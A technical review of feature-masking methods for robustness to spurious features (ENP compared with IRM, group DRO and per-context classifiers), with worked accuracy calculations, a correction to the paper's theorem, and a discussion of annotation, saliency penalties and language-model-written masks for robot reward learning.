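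Ghosal and colleagues restrict IRM to rules that use $x_1$ alone, since $x_1$ is the only feature with the same relation to the label in both contexts. They don't solve the constrained problem that defines IRM. Under this restriction, $b=0$ and the accuracy is 84.1% in each context. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* derives exact conditions under which the real objective recovers the best invariant predictor in a linear setting, but more often the objective fails to. The 84.1% is therefore best read as IRM's accuracy when it works.

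Context-based robust optimisation (conDRO) is group DRO with each group also split by context. For example, splitting the four Waterbirds groups into sharp and blurred photographs would make eight groups. Training on these groups minimises the contextual objective measured on the training examples.

In the two-context problem, each context has a single subpopulation, so conDRO has two groups. It also learns $b=0$. Setting $b=0.25a$ would raise accuracy in $c_1$ to 89.3% but lower it in $c_2$ to 74.9%, while $b=-0.25a$ would raise accuracy in $c_2$ to 86.8% but lower it in $c_1$ to 77.2%. Any nonzero weight on $x_2$ lowers accuracy in one context below 84.1%, so the worst-case objective gives $x_2$ no weight.

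No single linear rule can therefore do better than 84.1% in the worst context here. conDRO has succeeded by the contextual objective, and its accuracy is modest because it is restricted to one linear rule. A more flexible model could use $x_3$ to decide how to interpret $x_2$. Ghosal and colleagues accept that conDRO should reach the contextual optimum with unlimited data, but they criticize how it behaves with limited data.

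### Separate rules and masked inputs

The most direct way to use context labels is to train an independent classifier per context (ICC). A practitioner groups the training examples by context and trains a model in the ordinary way on each group. At test time, another model predicts the context, and the classifier for that context predicts the label. Like conDRO, ICC needs a context label on every training example.

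In $c_1$, ICC learns the rule with $b=4a$ and reaches 98.7% accuracy. In $c_2$, the best rule puts a small negative weight on $x_2$ ($b=-0.25a$), because a high $x_2$ there is weak evidence for the label −1. Its accuracy is $F(\sqrt{1.25})$, or 86.8%. No linear rule does better in either context.

ENP uses one set of weights for both contexts but changes the input. A feature predictor estimates which features are reliable, and a mask of ones and zeros removes the others before they reach the target model. If the masks are right, the target model receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $c_1$, and only $x_1$ in $c_2$. Since $x_2$ is set to zero in $c_2$, its weight has no effect there and can be chosen to suit $c_1$. The rule with $a=1$ and $b=4$ is optimal for both kinds of masked input, however common each context is. Its accuracy is 98.7% in $c_1$ and 84.1% in $c_2$, where it uses only $x_1$.

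| Method | Weight on $x_2$, with 1 on $x_1$ | Accuracy in $c_1$ | Accuracy in $c_2$ | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, as $p_c$ approaches 1 | 4 | 98.7% | 35.5% | 67.1% |
| IRM | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| conDRO | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| ICC, contexts known | 4 in $c_1$, −0.25 in $c_2$ | 98.7% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| ENP, perfect masks | 4 in $c_1$, masked in $c_2$ | 98.7% | 84.1% | 91.4% |

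The balanced average gives both contexts equal weight, even if one is rare. ENP beats IRM and conDRO by 7.3 points on this measure. The three methods tie on accuracy in the worst context, where ICC scores highest. Worst-context accuracy is closer to what Ghosal and colleagues set out to improve, but the paper's graphs plot the balanced average.

### Whether $x_2$ is spurious in the rare context

ENP does 2.7 points worse than ICC in $c_2$ because the mask discards $x_2$, which carries some information there. Ghosal and colleagues derive the best linear predictor for $c_2$ in their appendix, and it has the negative weight on $x_2$ described above. Since the predictor's output varies with $x_2$, the feature is reliable in $c_2$ by the paper's definition, and the mask should not hide it there.

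The appendix's justification for the mask is that $x_2$ is too noisy in $c_2$ to be predictive when $\gamma$ is small. This is a reasonable approximation, since at $\gamma = 0.01$ the mask lowers accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

But the definition doesn't allow for approximation. An annotator who followed it strictly would mark both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as reliable in both contexts. The masks would then be identical everywhere, and the target model would be trained in the ordinary way on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it could do no better than ERM's 35.5% in $c_2$. A mask can keep or remove a feature but can't reverse its sign, so masks suit stand-ins and backups much better than reversals. For a strong reversal, the annotator would need a way to mark that the feature counts in the opposite direction, or the target model would need the context as an input.

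### When the feature predictor makes mistakes

In this problem, predicting the reliable features means predicting the context from $x_3$. The best linear predictor is right with probability $F(\lVert\mu\rVert/\eta)$ in each context. Its accuracy is 90% when $\eta$ is about $0.78\lVert\mu\rVert$ and rises as $\eta$ shrinks.

The two possible mistakes have very different costs. If the predictor takes $c_1$ for $c_2$, the mask hides $x_2$ and the target model falls back on $x_1$, so accuracy on those examples drops from 98.7% to 84.1%. If it takes $c_2$ for $c_1$, the target model sees $x_2$ and gives it four times the weight of $x_1$, just where it points the wrong way. Accuracy drops from 84.1% to 35.5%. For a predictor that is right with probability $q$ in both contexts,

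$$\text{Acc}_1 = 0.987\,q + 0.841\,(1-q),\qquad \text{Acc}_2 = 0.841\,q + 0.355\,(1-q).$$

ICC faces the same risk, because if it predicts the wrong context, it uses the wrong classifier. The paper's theorem leaves this risk out of its figures for ICC by assuming that the context is known at test time, although the method as described has to predict it.

| Context predicted correctly | ENP in $c_1$ | ENP in $c_2$ | ENP balanced average | ICC balanced average |
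|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 98.0% | 81.7% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 80% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 94.4% | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.8% |

ENP's balanced average exceeds IRM's 84.1% when the predictor is right more than about 77% of the time. Its accuracy in the worst context at best equals IRM's, which requires perfect masks, and any mistake in $c_2$ puts it below IRM's. ICC needs a context predictor that is right about 95% of the time to beat IRM in the worst context.

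These thresholds apply to accuracy within each context. If $p_c$ is 0.95, a predictor that always marks $x_2$ as reliable is right on 95% of the data but on none of $c_2$, so ENP would get 35.5% there. The paper's proof avoids this by weighting the contexts equally in the predictor's training. A practitioner who reports only a feature predictor's pooled accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Since one kind of mistake reduces accuracy more than three times as much as the other, the predictor could also be adjusted to hide $x_2$ more often. If the cut-off of the predictor that is right 90% of the time were moved until it correctly hid $x_2$ in 99% of examples from $c_2$, it would recognise only about 59% of examples from $c_1$, assuming the same noise in $x_3$. ENP would then get 92.8% in $c_1$ and 83.6% in $c_2$. The balanced average would hardly change, at 88.2%, but accuracy in the worst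 context would rise by more than four points. Ghosal and colleagues don't consider this adjustment. It would need no extra annotation, but someone would have to know beforehand which mistake is worse.

The theorem assumes that the target model trained on correct masks, so all of this concerns only mistakes at test time. In practice, the feature predictor also supplies the masks for most of the training examples, so it would leave $x_2$ unmasked in some examples from $c_2$. ERM's result at $p_c = 0.95$ suggests that even a few such examples would make the target model put less weight on $x_2$, which would hurt it in $c_1$ and limit the damage in $c_2$.

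### A slip in the theorem

Theorem 5.1 in the paper's preprint gives the same accuracy formulas as above for IRM, conDRO, ERM and ICC. For ENP, it gives a lower bound, the product of the feature predictor's accuracy and the target model's accuracy with a correct mask. This bound counts every wrong mask as a wrong answer, so at $q = 0.9$ it is 88.9% for $c_1$, while the actual accuracy is 97.3%.

The bound for $c_2$ has a more serious problem. With a perfect feature predictor, Ghosal and colleagues give ENP's accuracy there as

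$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(-\frac{\rho_1}{\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^3}}\right),\qquad \rho_1=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}.$$

With the numbers used here, this is $F(1/\sqrt{65})$, or 54.9%. The proof removes $x_2$'s contribution to the mean but keeps its contribution to the variance. But the training objective in the same appendix masks $x_2$ by multiplying it by zero, which removes both contributions and gives the 84.1% that $x_1$ gets on its own.

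The slip matters because the printed formula would give ENP a balanced average of 76.8%, well below IRM, and reverse the paper's conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues report that ENP's average accuracy in their simulations falls slightly as $\gamma$ rises, and only the corrected formula has that pattern.

| $\gamma$ | ENP balanced average, $x_2$ set to zero | ENP balanced average, printed formula |
|---|---|---|
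| 0.1 | 92.0% | 75.6% |
| 0.25 | 91.4% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 79.4% |

The printed formula makes sense if the mask covers $x_2$ with random noise, which ENP also allows. If the noise had mean zero and the same variance as $x_2$ in $c_2$, a target model with $b=4a$ would get 54.9%. But a model trained on such inputs in both contexts would learn to put less weight on $x_2$, so the formula wouldn't describe the method's best result.

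Corollary 5.2, which the paper titles "Almost Bayes optimality of ENP", inherits the slip. It compares ENP with the Bayes optimal predictor, the one with the highest possible accuracy, as the feature predictor becomes perfect. In $c_1$ the ratio of the two accuracies approaches 1, which is correct. In $c_2$ the corollary gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{erfc}\big(-\rho_1/\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^3}\big)}{\mathrm{erfc}(-\rho_1)},$$

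which is about 0.65 here and falls towards 0.59 as $\gamma$ shrinks, so the title hardly fits. The denominator is also wrong, since it is IRM's accuracy and not the optimal accuracy that the paper derives for ICC. Correcting both parts gives 84.1% divided by 86.8%, or 0.97, and the ratio approaches 1 as $\gamma$ shrinks. The claim in the title is therefore true of a mask that sets features to zero, although the printed formula doesn't support it.

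### The cost of having few examples from the rare context

With unlimited data and a good context predictor, ICC beats ENP. The argument for ENP is that it makes better use of small samples. At $p_c = 0.95$, a training set of 100 examples contains about five from $c_2$. ICC trains its second classifier on only those five, even though $x_1$ behaves identically in both contexts and the other 95 examples could help. ENP trains one target model on all 100.

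Theorem B.9 in the paper puts this in terms of the generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training examples and its loss on new ones. For a training set of $n$ examples, the upper bounds on this gap in $c_2$ shrink in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(1-p_c)}}\ \text{ for ICC}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{ for ENP}.$$

ICC's bound is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-p_c}$. This factor is about 4.5 when 5% of the data comes from $c_2$ and 10 when 1% does.

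The theorem compares upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. The bound for ENP also assumes correct masks on every example. The proof is also incomplete, because a bound based on all $n$ examples limits only the average error over the mixture of contexts. Bounding the error in $c_2$ alone requires showing that what the model learns about $x_1$ in $c_1$ carries over to $c_2$. The appendix gives a reason to expect this but doesn't prove it.

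The intuition holds for this distribution, and a simpler classifier shows the size of the effect. Suppose each feature has 20 coordinates and the weights on $x_1$ are the average of $y\,x_1$ over the training examples, which is a natural estimate of $\mu$. With 100 examples, this classifier gets about 82% accuracy in $c_2$ from $x_1$ alone, close to the 84.1% possible with unlimited data. With five examples, it gets about 67%. That drop of about 15 points is much larger than the 2.7 points that ICC could gain by using $x_2$ correctly.

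The advantage depends on the contexts sharing a feature. If $x_1$ had a different relation to the label in $c_2$, examples from $c_1$ would teach the target model the wrong weight, and separate classifiers would be safer. The advantage also shrinks with more data. With 10,000 examples, ICC would have about 500 from $c_2$, enough for the same averaging rule to come within a point of the limit.

### Simulations with 100 examples and a small network

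Ghosal and colleagues also ran all five methods on data from this distribution, varying $\gamma$ and repeating each run five times. With linear rules and effectively unlimited data, the methods ranked as the theory predicted. IRM and conDRO performed similarly, and ERM did worse than chance in $c_2$.

With 100 training examples, ICC did poorly, as expected. conDRO also did poorly, but for a different reason. It focuses training on a handful of examples from $c_2$, and a linear rule with many weights can fit them by memorising the random noise in $x_2$ and $x_3$. This lowers the loss on that group but doesn't improve accuracy on new examples. ENP stayed closer to its result with unlimited data because its mask for $c_2$ sets $x_2$ and $x_3$ to zero, which leaves no noise in them to memorise.

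The third set of runs replaced the linear rule with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 512 units. This test is important because much of the trouble in the theory comes from the limits of linear rules. A network can use $x_3$ to choose between two ways of treating $x_2$. It could even identify the context from $x_2$ alone, because the variance of $x_2$ is $1/\gamma^2$ times as large in $c_2$ (16 times at $\gamma = 0.25$), which is easy to detect with many coordinates. So in principle, ERM and conDRO could learn the right rule for each context.

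With so few examples, IRM still did poorly because it had to ignore $x_2$, and the other three baselines still did poorly because they had too little data. Ghosal and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem for a network that has to learn everything at once. It has to tell the contexts apart to learn how to use $x_2$, but the only thing in its training signal that separates them is that $x_2$ works differently in each. Feature annotations give the network a direct signal for telling them apart. In a final set of runs, the feature predictor improved as a larger share of the training examples had annotations, and ENP's accuracy rose with it.

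These simulations test the theory on data that meets all its assumptions, including a shared feature that never changes and a context that a linear rule can infer from $x_3$. Ghosal and colleagues don't report their values of $d$, $\sigma$, $\eta$ or $p_c$, which strongly affect the size of the gaps. More coordinates give conDRO more noise to memorise, and a smaller share of $c_2$ leaves ICC with fewer examples. A noisier $x_3$ would hurt ENP. Even with unlimited data, its balanced average falls below IRM's once $\eta$ exceeds about 1.36 times $\lVert\mu\rVert$.

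## Annotating features and training in two stages

In those simulations, a formula supplied the correct mask for every annotated example, but on real data people have to do this. Practitioners using ENP must decide for themselves what these people should mark, how many examples they should cover and how the target model should use the result.

### The procedure

The method starts with a named set of candidate features and a small part of the training set. For each example x in that part, people record a mask m that marks each feature as reliable (1) or spurious (0).

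Train the feature predictor g to output m from x.
For every other training example, set m = g(x).

Train the target model f:
    for each training example (x, y, m):
        x' = perturb(x, m)      # changes only features with m = 0
        adjust f so that f(x') is closer to y

For a new input x:
    m = g(x)
    make K copies of x with perturb(x, m)
    output the average of f over the K copies
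```

Suppose a system trained this way is driving towards a crosswalk while the car in the next lane brakes. The feature predictor estimates how likely each feature is to be reliable, and the mask keeps the features whose estimates are above 0.5. All the values are invented.

| Feature | Value | Estimate | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 40 km/h | 0.99 | 1 |
| Distance to the next crosswalk | 30 m | 0.98 | 1 |
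| Speed of the car in the next lane | 15 km/h and falling | 0.93 | 1 |
| Speed of a van on a side street | 25 km/h | 0.04 | 0 |

The system makes eight copies of this input, giving the van a random speed in each, and the target model scores them. All eight show a car braking just before a crosswalk, so the average score favours stopping.

Half a kilometre later, the same car brakes to turn left. There is no crosswalk nearby, so the feature predictor now gives that car's speed a low reliability estimate. Each of the eight copies contains a random speed for the car, and their average score favours driving on.

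### Naming and marking the features

A candidate feature can be as small as a pixel or as large as a vehicle. Ghosal and colleagues used pixels for bird photographs, three numbers for a control task and whole road users for driving data. Large features are quicker to mark, but removing one can also remove information the model needs. If the only way to ignore the next car's speed is to delete the car, the target model also loses the car's position, which matters for changing lanes. Naming features is easiest when a system already works with concepts that people understand, so the paper calls concept bottleneck models, which build such concepts into the network, an ideal setting for ENP.

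The formal definition of a reliable feature refers to the best robust predictor, which nobody has when annotation begins, so annotators have to judge reliability themselves. They should do so without seeing the label, for reasons explained below under leaking masks.

If 2% of the data comes from crosswalks, a random sample of 1,000 examples includes only about 20 from crosswalks. A practitioner who can find more crosswalks, for instance on a map, could annotate examples from those as well.

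The feature predictor can be much smaller than the target model. Ghosal and colleagues used a lightweight network for the driving data, arguing that the rules for which road users matter are easier to learn than driving. For the birds, their predictor only had to detect whether a photograph was corrupted. They then used known outlines of each bird, even for the test images, to turn that answer into a mask over pixels. A deployed system would need another model to find the outlines.

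### Context labels or feature annotations

Group DRO with context (conDRO) and separate classifiers (ICC) need a context label on every training example, while ENP needs masks on only a fraction of them. ENP's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a practitioner could estimate context labels from a few labelled samples, as earlier work mentioned in *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) did for group labels.

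A mask can also take longer to make than a context label. If each scene contains 20 road users and the annotator judges every one, 1,000 masks take 20,000 judgements, while labelling the context of 10,000 scenes takes 10,000. Annotators can save time by clicking only on the road users that matter. For the corrupted birds, the two kinds of annotation take the same effort, because judging whether the bird is clear determines both the context and the mask.

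Ghosal and colleagues also make a better argument, which is about feasibility. An expert can easily say that the next car's speed matters at a crosswalk. It is harder to know in advance that crosswalks should form a separate context, and harder still to divide a whole driving dataset into contexts. They couldn't test conDRO on their driving data because they had no suitable list of contexts. Masks don't require such a list, and ten features allow 1,024 masks.

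Unlike masks, however, context labels can handle reversals and let a practitioner measure accuracy in the worst context. A project that uses ENP will therefore still need some context labels on its test data.

No published work since 2023 seems to apply ENP itself to a new problem, but some newer methods also control which features a model uses. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces annotations on individual examples with written instructions, such as to ignore the background. It freezes a model that handles text, images and sound, and adds a small set of trainable weights for each kind of evidence. The instruction determines how strongly each set of weights acts, from 0 to 1. These settings depend only on the instruction, so a person or another model must still choose the right instruction for each input. ENP's feature predictor makes the equivalent choice automatically.

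### Zeros, noise and random values

The simplest way to hide a feature is to set it to zero, but this works only if zero means "absent". If the next car's speed becomes zero, the input describes a stopped car, which is even stronger evidence of a pedestrian than braking. ENP avoids this problem because the driving model's input has a separate entry for whether each road user's data is valid, and ENP sets that entry to zero too. In training, ENP deletes road users marked as spurious with a probability of only 10%, so it discourages their use less than hiding them every time would.

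For the birds, Ghosal and colleagues added random noise to the spurious pixels. Noise leaves much of the picture intact, but it may not hide the background well enough. If each pixel gets independent noise, the average colour of 10,000 background pixels is 100 times less noisy than the colour of a single pixel, so a network could still tell water from forest.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analysed a simple version of this problem. Their linear model has $D$ irrelevant features that match the target exactly in training, and one relevant feature that matches it with noise of variance $1/r$. Training with noise added to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of

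$$\frac{r}{r+D}.$$

If $r$ is 10, this weight is 0.5 with ten irrelevant features but only 0.01 with 990. Replacing the whole background with one from another photograph would avoid the problem, because no trace of the original background would remain to average out.

In the control task, the feature was the previous action, which ENP replaced with one of the three possible actions, chosen at random. The new value carries no information about the old one, but a target model given only the altered input can't tell whether the value is real. In their general description of ENP, Ghosal and colleagues give the target model the mask as well as the input, which solves this problem.

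Random perturbations make the target model's output vary from copy to copy, so ENP averages the model's scores over several copies at test time. Averaging over 16 copies cuts the random variation to a quarter of what it is with one copy but takes 16 times as much computation, whereas zeroing needs only one copy.

Averaging can also undo the masking. Suppose that the target model's score is $e + bz$, where $e$ comes from the reliable features and $z$ is the feature to hide. With many copies, the average approaches

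$$e+bz \ \text{ for added noise with mean zero},\qquad e+b\bar z \ \text{ for random replacement values},$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the replacement values. For a linear model, then, averaging cancels the noise and restores the hidden feature, while random replacement leaves only a constant. A neural network doesn't have to behave like this, since it can learn to disregard a noisy region. Still, a practitioner who adds noise should check that the averaged output doesn't change with the hidden feature.

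### Penalties on saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly a model's output depends on each part of the input, and the usual measure is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that part. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed training with a penalty on the gradient of features that people had marked as irrelevant. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for reliable features, the loss is

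$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\lVert (1-m)\odot\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method needs no perturbed copies, but Ghosal and colleagues avoided it because earlier work had found saliency methods fragile.

The gradient describes only how a model responds to very small changes around one input. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane, with a penalty on its sensitivity to the vertical position. The boundary between the two classes was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved between those points, so the predicted class still depended on the vertical position. Making the whole model smoother fixed this, but smoothing also makes it harder for a model to learn from the features it should use.

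Penalties have improved since then. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient they can find as the irrelevant features vary, so small gradients at the training points alone don't satisfy the penalty. One test used photographs of skin lesions in which about half the benign cases contained a coloured patch.

| Training method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
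|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| New penalty, random sampling | 87.3% | 78.2% |

The original penalty raised accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points, while the new one raised both. Heo and colleagues also got their best results by combining perturbations with a gradient penalty. The objection to saliency is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, although these experiments involved features that a model should always ignore. A model trained with a penalty alone has no mask at test time and must identify the context itself.

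### The circularity in end-to-end training

Ghosal and colleagues took their chicken-and-egg argument from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes a system that has to adapt to a new kitchen. To learn where to look for ingredients, it must already cook well enough to benefit from finding them, but it needs the ingredients to learn to cook. The solution was to give each training kitchen an ID and train the two skills with separate objectives.

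In the two-bit example with equally common contexts, a learner that tries one feature at a time also finds no improvement to build on. A small network can still learn the rule because some of its units respond to combinations of features from the start, so the circularity slows learning but doesn't prevent it. This is a bigger problem with many features and little data, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and many useless pairs will look informative by chance in a small sample.

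Context labels could resolve the circularity just as feature annotations do. The kitchen ID is closer to a context label than to a mask, and ICC already trains a context predictor. conDRO uses its labels only to form groups, so the network must still learn to infer the contexts. The argument supports training in two stages with either kind of annotation.

Training a feature selector and a target model together from the final labels alone would save the cost of annotating features. Researchers have tried this on text to show which words a classifier uses. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) found that the classifier tends to overfit to whatever the selector chooses because it never receives the rest of the text, which can make a poor early choice permanent.

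Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that a classifier can fit its training data even when the selected words carry little evidence. They gave a classifier a random 10% of the text of each beer review and trained it to judge what the review said about aroma. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little evidence. The first classifier did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training set. ENP avoids this feedback because its feature predictor learns from people's annotations, not from the target model's success.

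### How many annotations the feature predictor needs

Ghosal and colleagues measured the feature predictor's accuracy with different amounts of annotation. Corrupted Waterbirds is a version of Waterbirds in which they blurred and cropped 5% of the birds. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recordings of real traffic. Its percentages refer to the scenes that humans annotated.

| Share used | Corrupted Waterbirds | Waymo |
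|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 61% |
| 0.5% | 90% | – |
| 1% | 95.3% | 77% |
| 2% | 97.5% | – |
| 5% | 99.7% | 83% |
| 10% | 99.9% | – |
| 20% | – | 84.9% |
| 50% | – | 85% |

The first two bird results are less impressive than they look, because only 5% of the birds are corrupted. A predictor that labeled every photograph clear would be right 95% of the time on data with the same mix. If the training set is the same size as in standard Waterbirds, annotating 0.5% of it covers about 24 photographs, and only one or two of those would be corrupted. When 5% or more of the data is annotated, the predictor is clearly detecting the corruption. But a heavy blur is easy to detect, and so was the feature in the control task, where annotating 10% of the data gave 100% validation accuracy.

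On Waymo, going from 5% to 20% of the annotated scenes adds 1.9 points, but going from 20% to 50% adds only 0.1, so more annotations of the same kind would probably not help much. The small predictor may be unable to learn finer distinctions, its inputs may lack something that the annotators could see, or the annotations may be inconsistent.

Asking two people to mark the same scenes would help distinguish between these explanations. If each person independently made mistakes on 15% of road users, they would agree on about 75% of them ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$), and even a perfect predictor would match one person's marks only 85% of the time. If they agreed on 95%, a perfect predictor would match one person's marks about 97% of the time, which would suggest that the problem lies in the model or its inputs.

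At 85% accuracy per road user, the predictor also makes at least one mistake in many scenes. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every road user right in only about 20% of scenes with ten road users. How much this matters depends on which road users it gets wrong.

Ghitu and colleagues report that their penalty also works with masks on 20% of the training examples. But they found that when a general penalty on large weights stayed at full strength, several methods did about equally well regardless of the number of masks. The general penalty may therefore have produced most of the benefit, so a practitioner testing a small annotation budget should also run the same training with no annotations.

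### How the method fails

The `perturb` step changes only features that someone has named. If the mask hides the next car's speed but the input also includes a camera image showing that car's brake lights, the target model can recover the hidden information. This failure shows up as errors that remain even when a person supplies the correct masks. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that suppressing some shortcuts can make a model rely more on others.

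Having several annotators mark the same examples reveals where they disagree. Disagreement may also make the predictor's accuracy plateau early. Some disagreements do more harm than others. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged their masks, enlarging the area marked irrelevant did the most harm, because it covered useful features, while shrinking it did little. In the two-context calculation, by contrast, revealing a misleading feature was the more harmful mistake. A practitioner should find out which mistake is worse for the task before telling annotators what to do when they are unsure.

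A context that is missing from the training data is harder to notice. The feature predictor will still output a mask for it, perhaps with high confidence, and a random validation set will lack it too. One test is to leave a known context, such as roundabouts, out of training and check the masks the predictor outputs for it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that future systems could query an expert at test time.

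Masks can also leak information about the label. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selector as leaking the label if knowing which features it chose changes the probability of the label beyond what those features' values already imply. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proved that this can happen even when the selector picks only one feature. If there are no more classes than features, a jointly trained selector can select feature 1 to signal class 1, feature 2 to signal class 2, and so on. *Hide&Seek* (2026) found that two such methods, L2X and INVASE, can leak even without that limit on the number of classes.

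ENP doesn't reward its feature predictor for signalling the label, but annotators might accidentally reveal the label through the masks. If they watch a driver stop and only then mark the next car as relevant, the mask encodes the label. Masks could also reveal the label in the skin-lesion data, where only benign photographs with patches have them. Blanking out the marked patches would leave blank areas only in benign photographs, and a network could use those areas just as it had used the patches.

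One way to check whether annotators used the label when making the masks is to train a small model to predict the label from the masks alone. High accuracy doesn't always mean they did, because a mask that indicates a crosswalk also indicates a place where pedestrians are more common. If the target model does much better with the annotators' masks than with predicted ones, the annotators may have used the label, although errors in the predicted masks can also cause a gap.

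Finally, the feature predictor can also rely on a shortcut, since it learns in the ordinary way from a small dataset. If most of the annotated crosswalks are in towns, it may treat buildings as the sign of a crosswalk. It would then hide the next car's braking at a rural crosswalk and reveal it on a city street without one. Its overall accuracy could still be high, so a practitioner has to measure accuracy separately on these unusual combinations and annotate more of them if it is low. ENP was meant to prevent this kind of failure in the target model, but the failure is easier to find in the feature predictor because a person can look at a mask and see that it is wrong.

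## Using a language model to say which features matter

People can often see that a mask is wrong because they know from common sense which features a task needs. A large language model, trained on a vast amount of human writing, may have enough of this common sense to write the masks itself. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Masked IRL* with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The context is the user's instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and OpenAI's GPT-4o works out which of the robot's measurements are relevant to it.

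### One demonstration fits many preferences

A robot can learn a task from demonstrations, for example when a person guides its arm by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), training looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each state of the robot and its surroundings, under which the demonstrated paths score well. In a new scene, the robot can then choose the path with the highest total score. Masked IRL makes the standard assumption that people usually demonstrate good paths but sometimes make mistakes. If $R_\theta(\tau\mid\ell)$ is the total reward of path $\tau$ under instruction $\ell$, then

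$$p(\tau \mid \ell,\theta) \propto e^{R_\theta(\tau\mid\ell)},$$

and training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrated paths most probable.

One demonstration is rarely enough to tell what the person wanted. The simulated users in the experiments could care about five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could count for a path, count against it or not matter, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the one where no feature matters.

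In a made-up example, a demonstrated path stays 20 cm farther from the laptop than the shortest path and 10 cm closer to the person, and the two paths are the same on the other three features. The demonstrated path scores higher under 108 of the 242 preferences. If the instruction makes clear that only the laptop matters, just two preferences remain, avoiding the laptop or approaching it, and the demonstration shows that the user wants to avoid it.

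### From an instruction to a penalty

The state is a list of 19 numbers. Twelve give the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, six give the positions of the person and the laptop, and one gives the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and returns a mask with a 1 for each number the robot needs and a 0 for the rest. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop and drops the other 13 numbers.

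The obvious way to use a mask is explicit masking, which sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. Hwang and colleagues prefer implicit masking, which leaves the input intact but penalises the reward model if its output changes when an irrelevant number changes. Let $s^{(j)}$ be the state $s$ with random noise between 0 and 1 added to component $j$, and let $m^{(j)}$ be the mask for that component. The masking loss is

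$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\ell,m}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j}\big(1-m^{(j)}\big)\,\Big|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r_\theta(s\mid\ell)\Big|,$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward of a single state. Training minimises the ordinary IRL loss plus $\lambda$ times this one, with $\lambda = 10$ in simulation and 1 for the real robot.

In an invented example, the state consists of the positions of a mug, a laptop and a person, which are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres along a table. The user wants the mug kept away from the laptop, so the mask marks only the person as irrelevant. Partway through training, the reward model adds the distance between the mug and the laptop to half the distance between the mug and the person, which gives 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. The noise is 0.4 each time.

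| Component | Mask | Reward after adding 0.4 | Change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Laptop | 1 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With $\lambda = 10$, this state adds 2.0 to the training loss. The model can avoid that penalty by giving the person's position no weight, even if the demonstrations happen to contain a pattern involving the person.

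After training, the reward model needs only the state and the instruction, not a mask. It converts the instruction into multipliers and offsets, which it applies to the 19 numbers before scoring them. "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" can therefore have the same mask but opposite rewards, a reversal that a mask alone can't represent.

The noise is large, so the penalty covers more than the tiny changes a gradient measures. But the noise changes one number at a time, and changing one entry of a rotation matrix almost always produces a matrix that matches no possible orientation. So part of the penalty applies to states the robot will never encounter.

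### What happens when the mask is wrong

Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant in the three-component example. Explicit masking sets the laptop's position to 0 in every scene, so the model can't learn to avoid the real laptop, however many demonstrations it is trained on. Implicit masking penalises the model for using the laptop's position but leaves it in the input, so the model can still learn to use it from the demonstrations. How much it does so depends on $\lambda$, and with a very large $\lambda$ the two methods would behave much alike.

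Hwang and colleagues tested both kinds of masking with GPT-4o's masks and with correct masks derived from the simulated users' preferences. The baseline was a reward model that received the instruction but no mask. They trained on 40 preferences, fine-tuned on 30 others, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Their main measure was the win rate, or how often the learned reward is higher for the better of two new paths.

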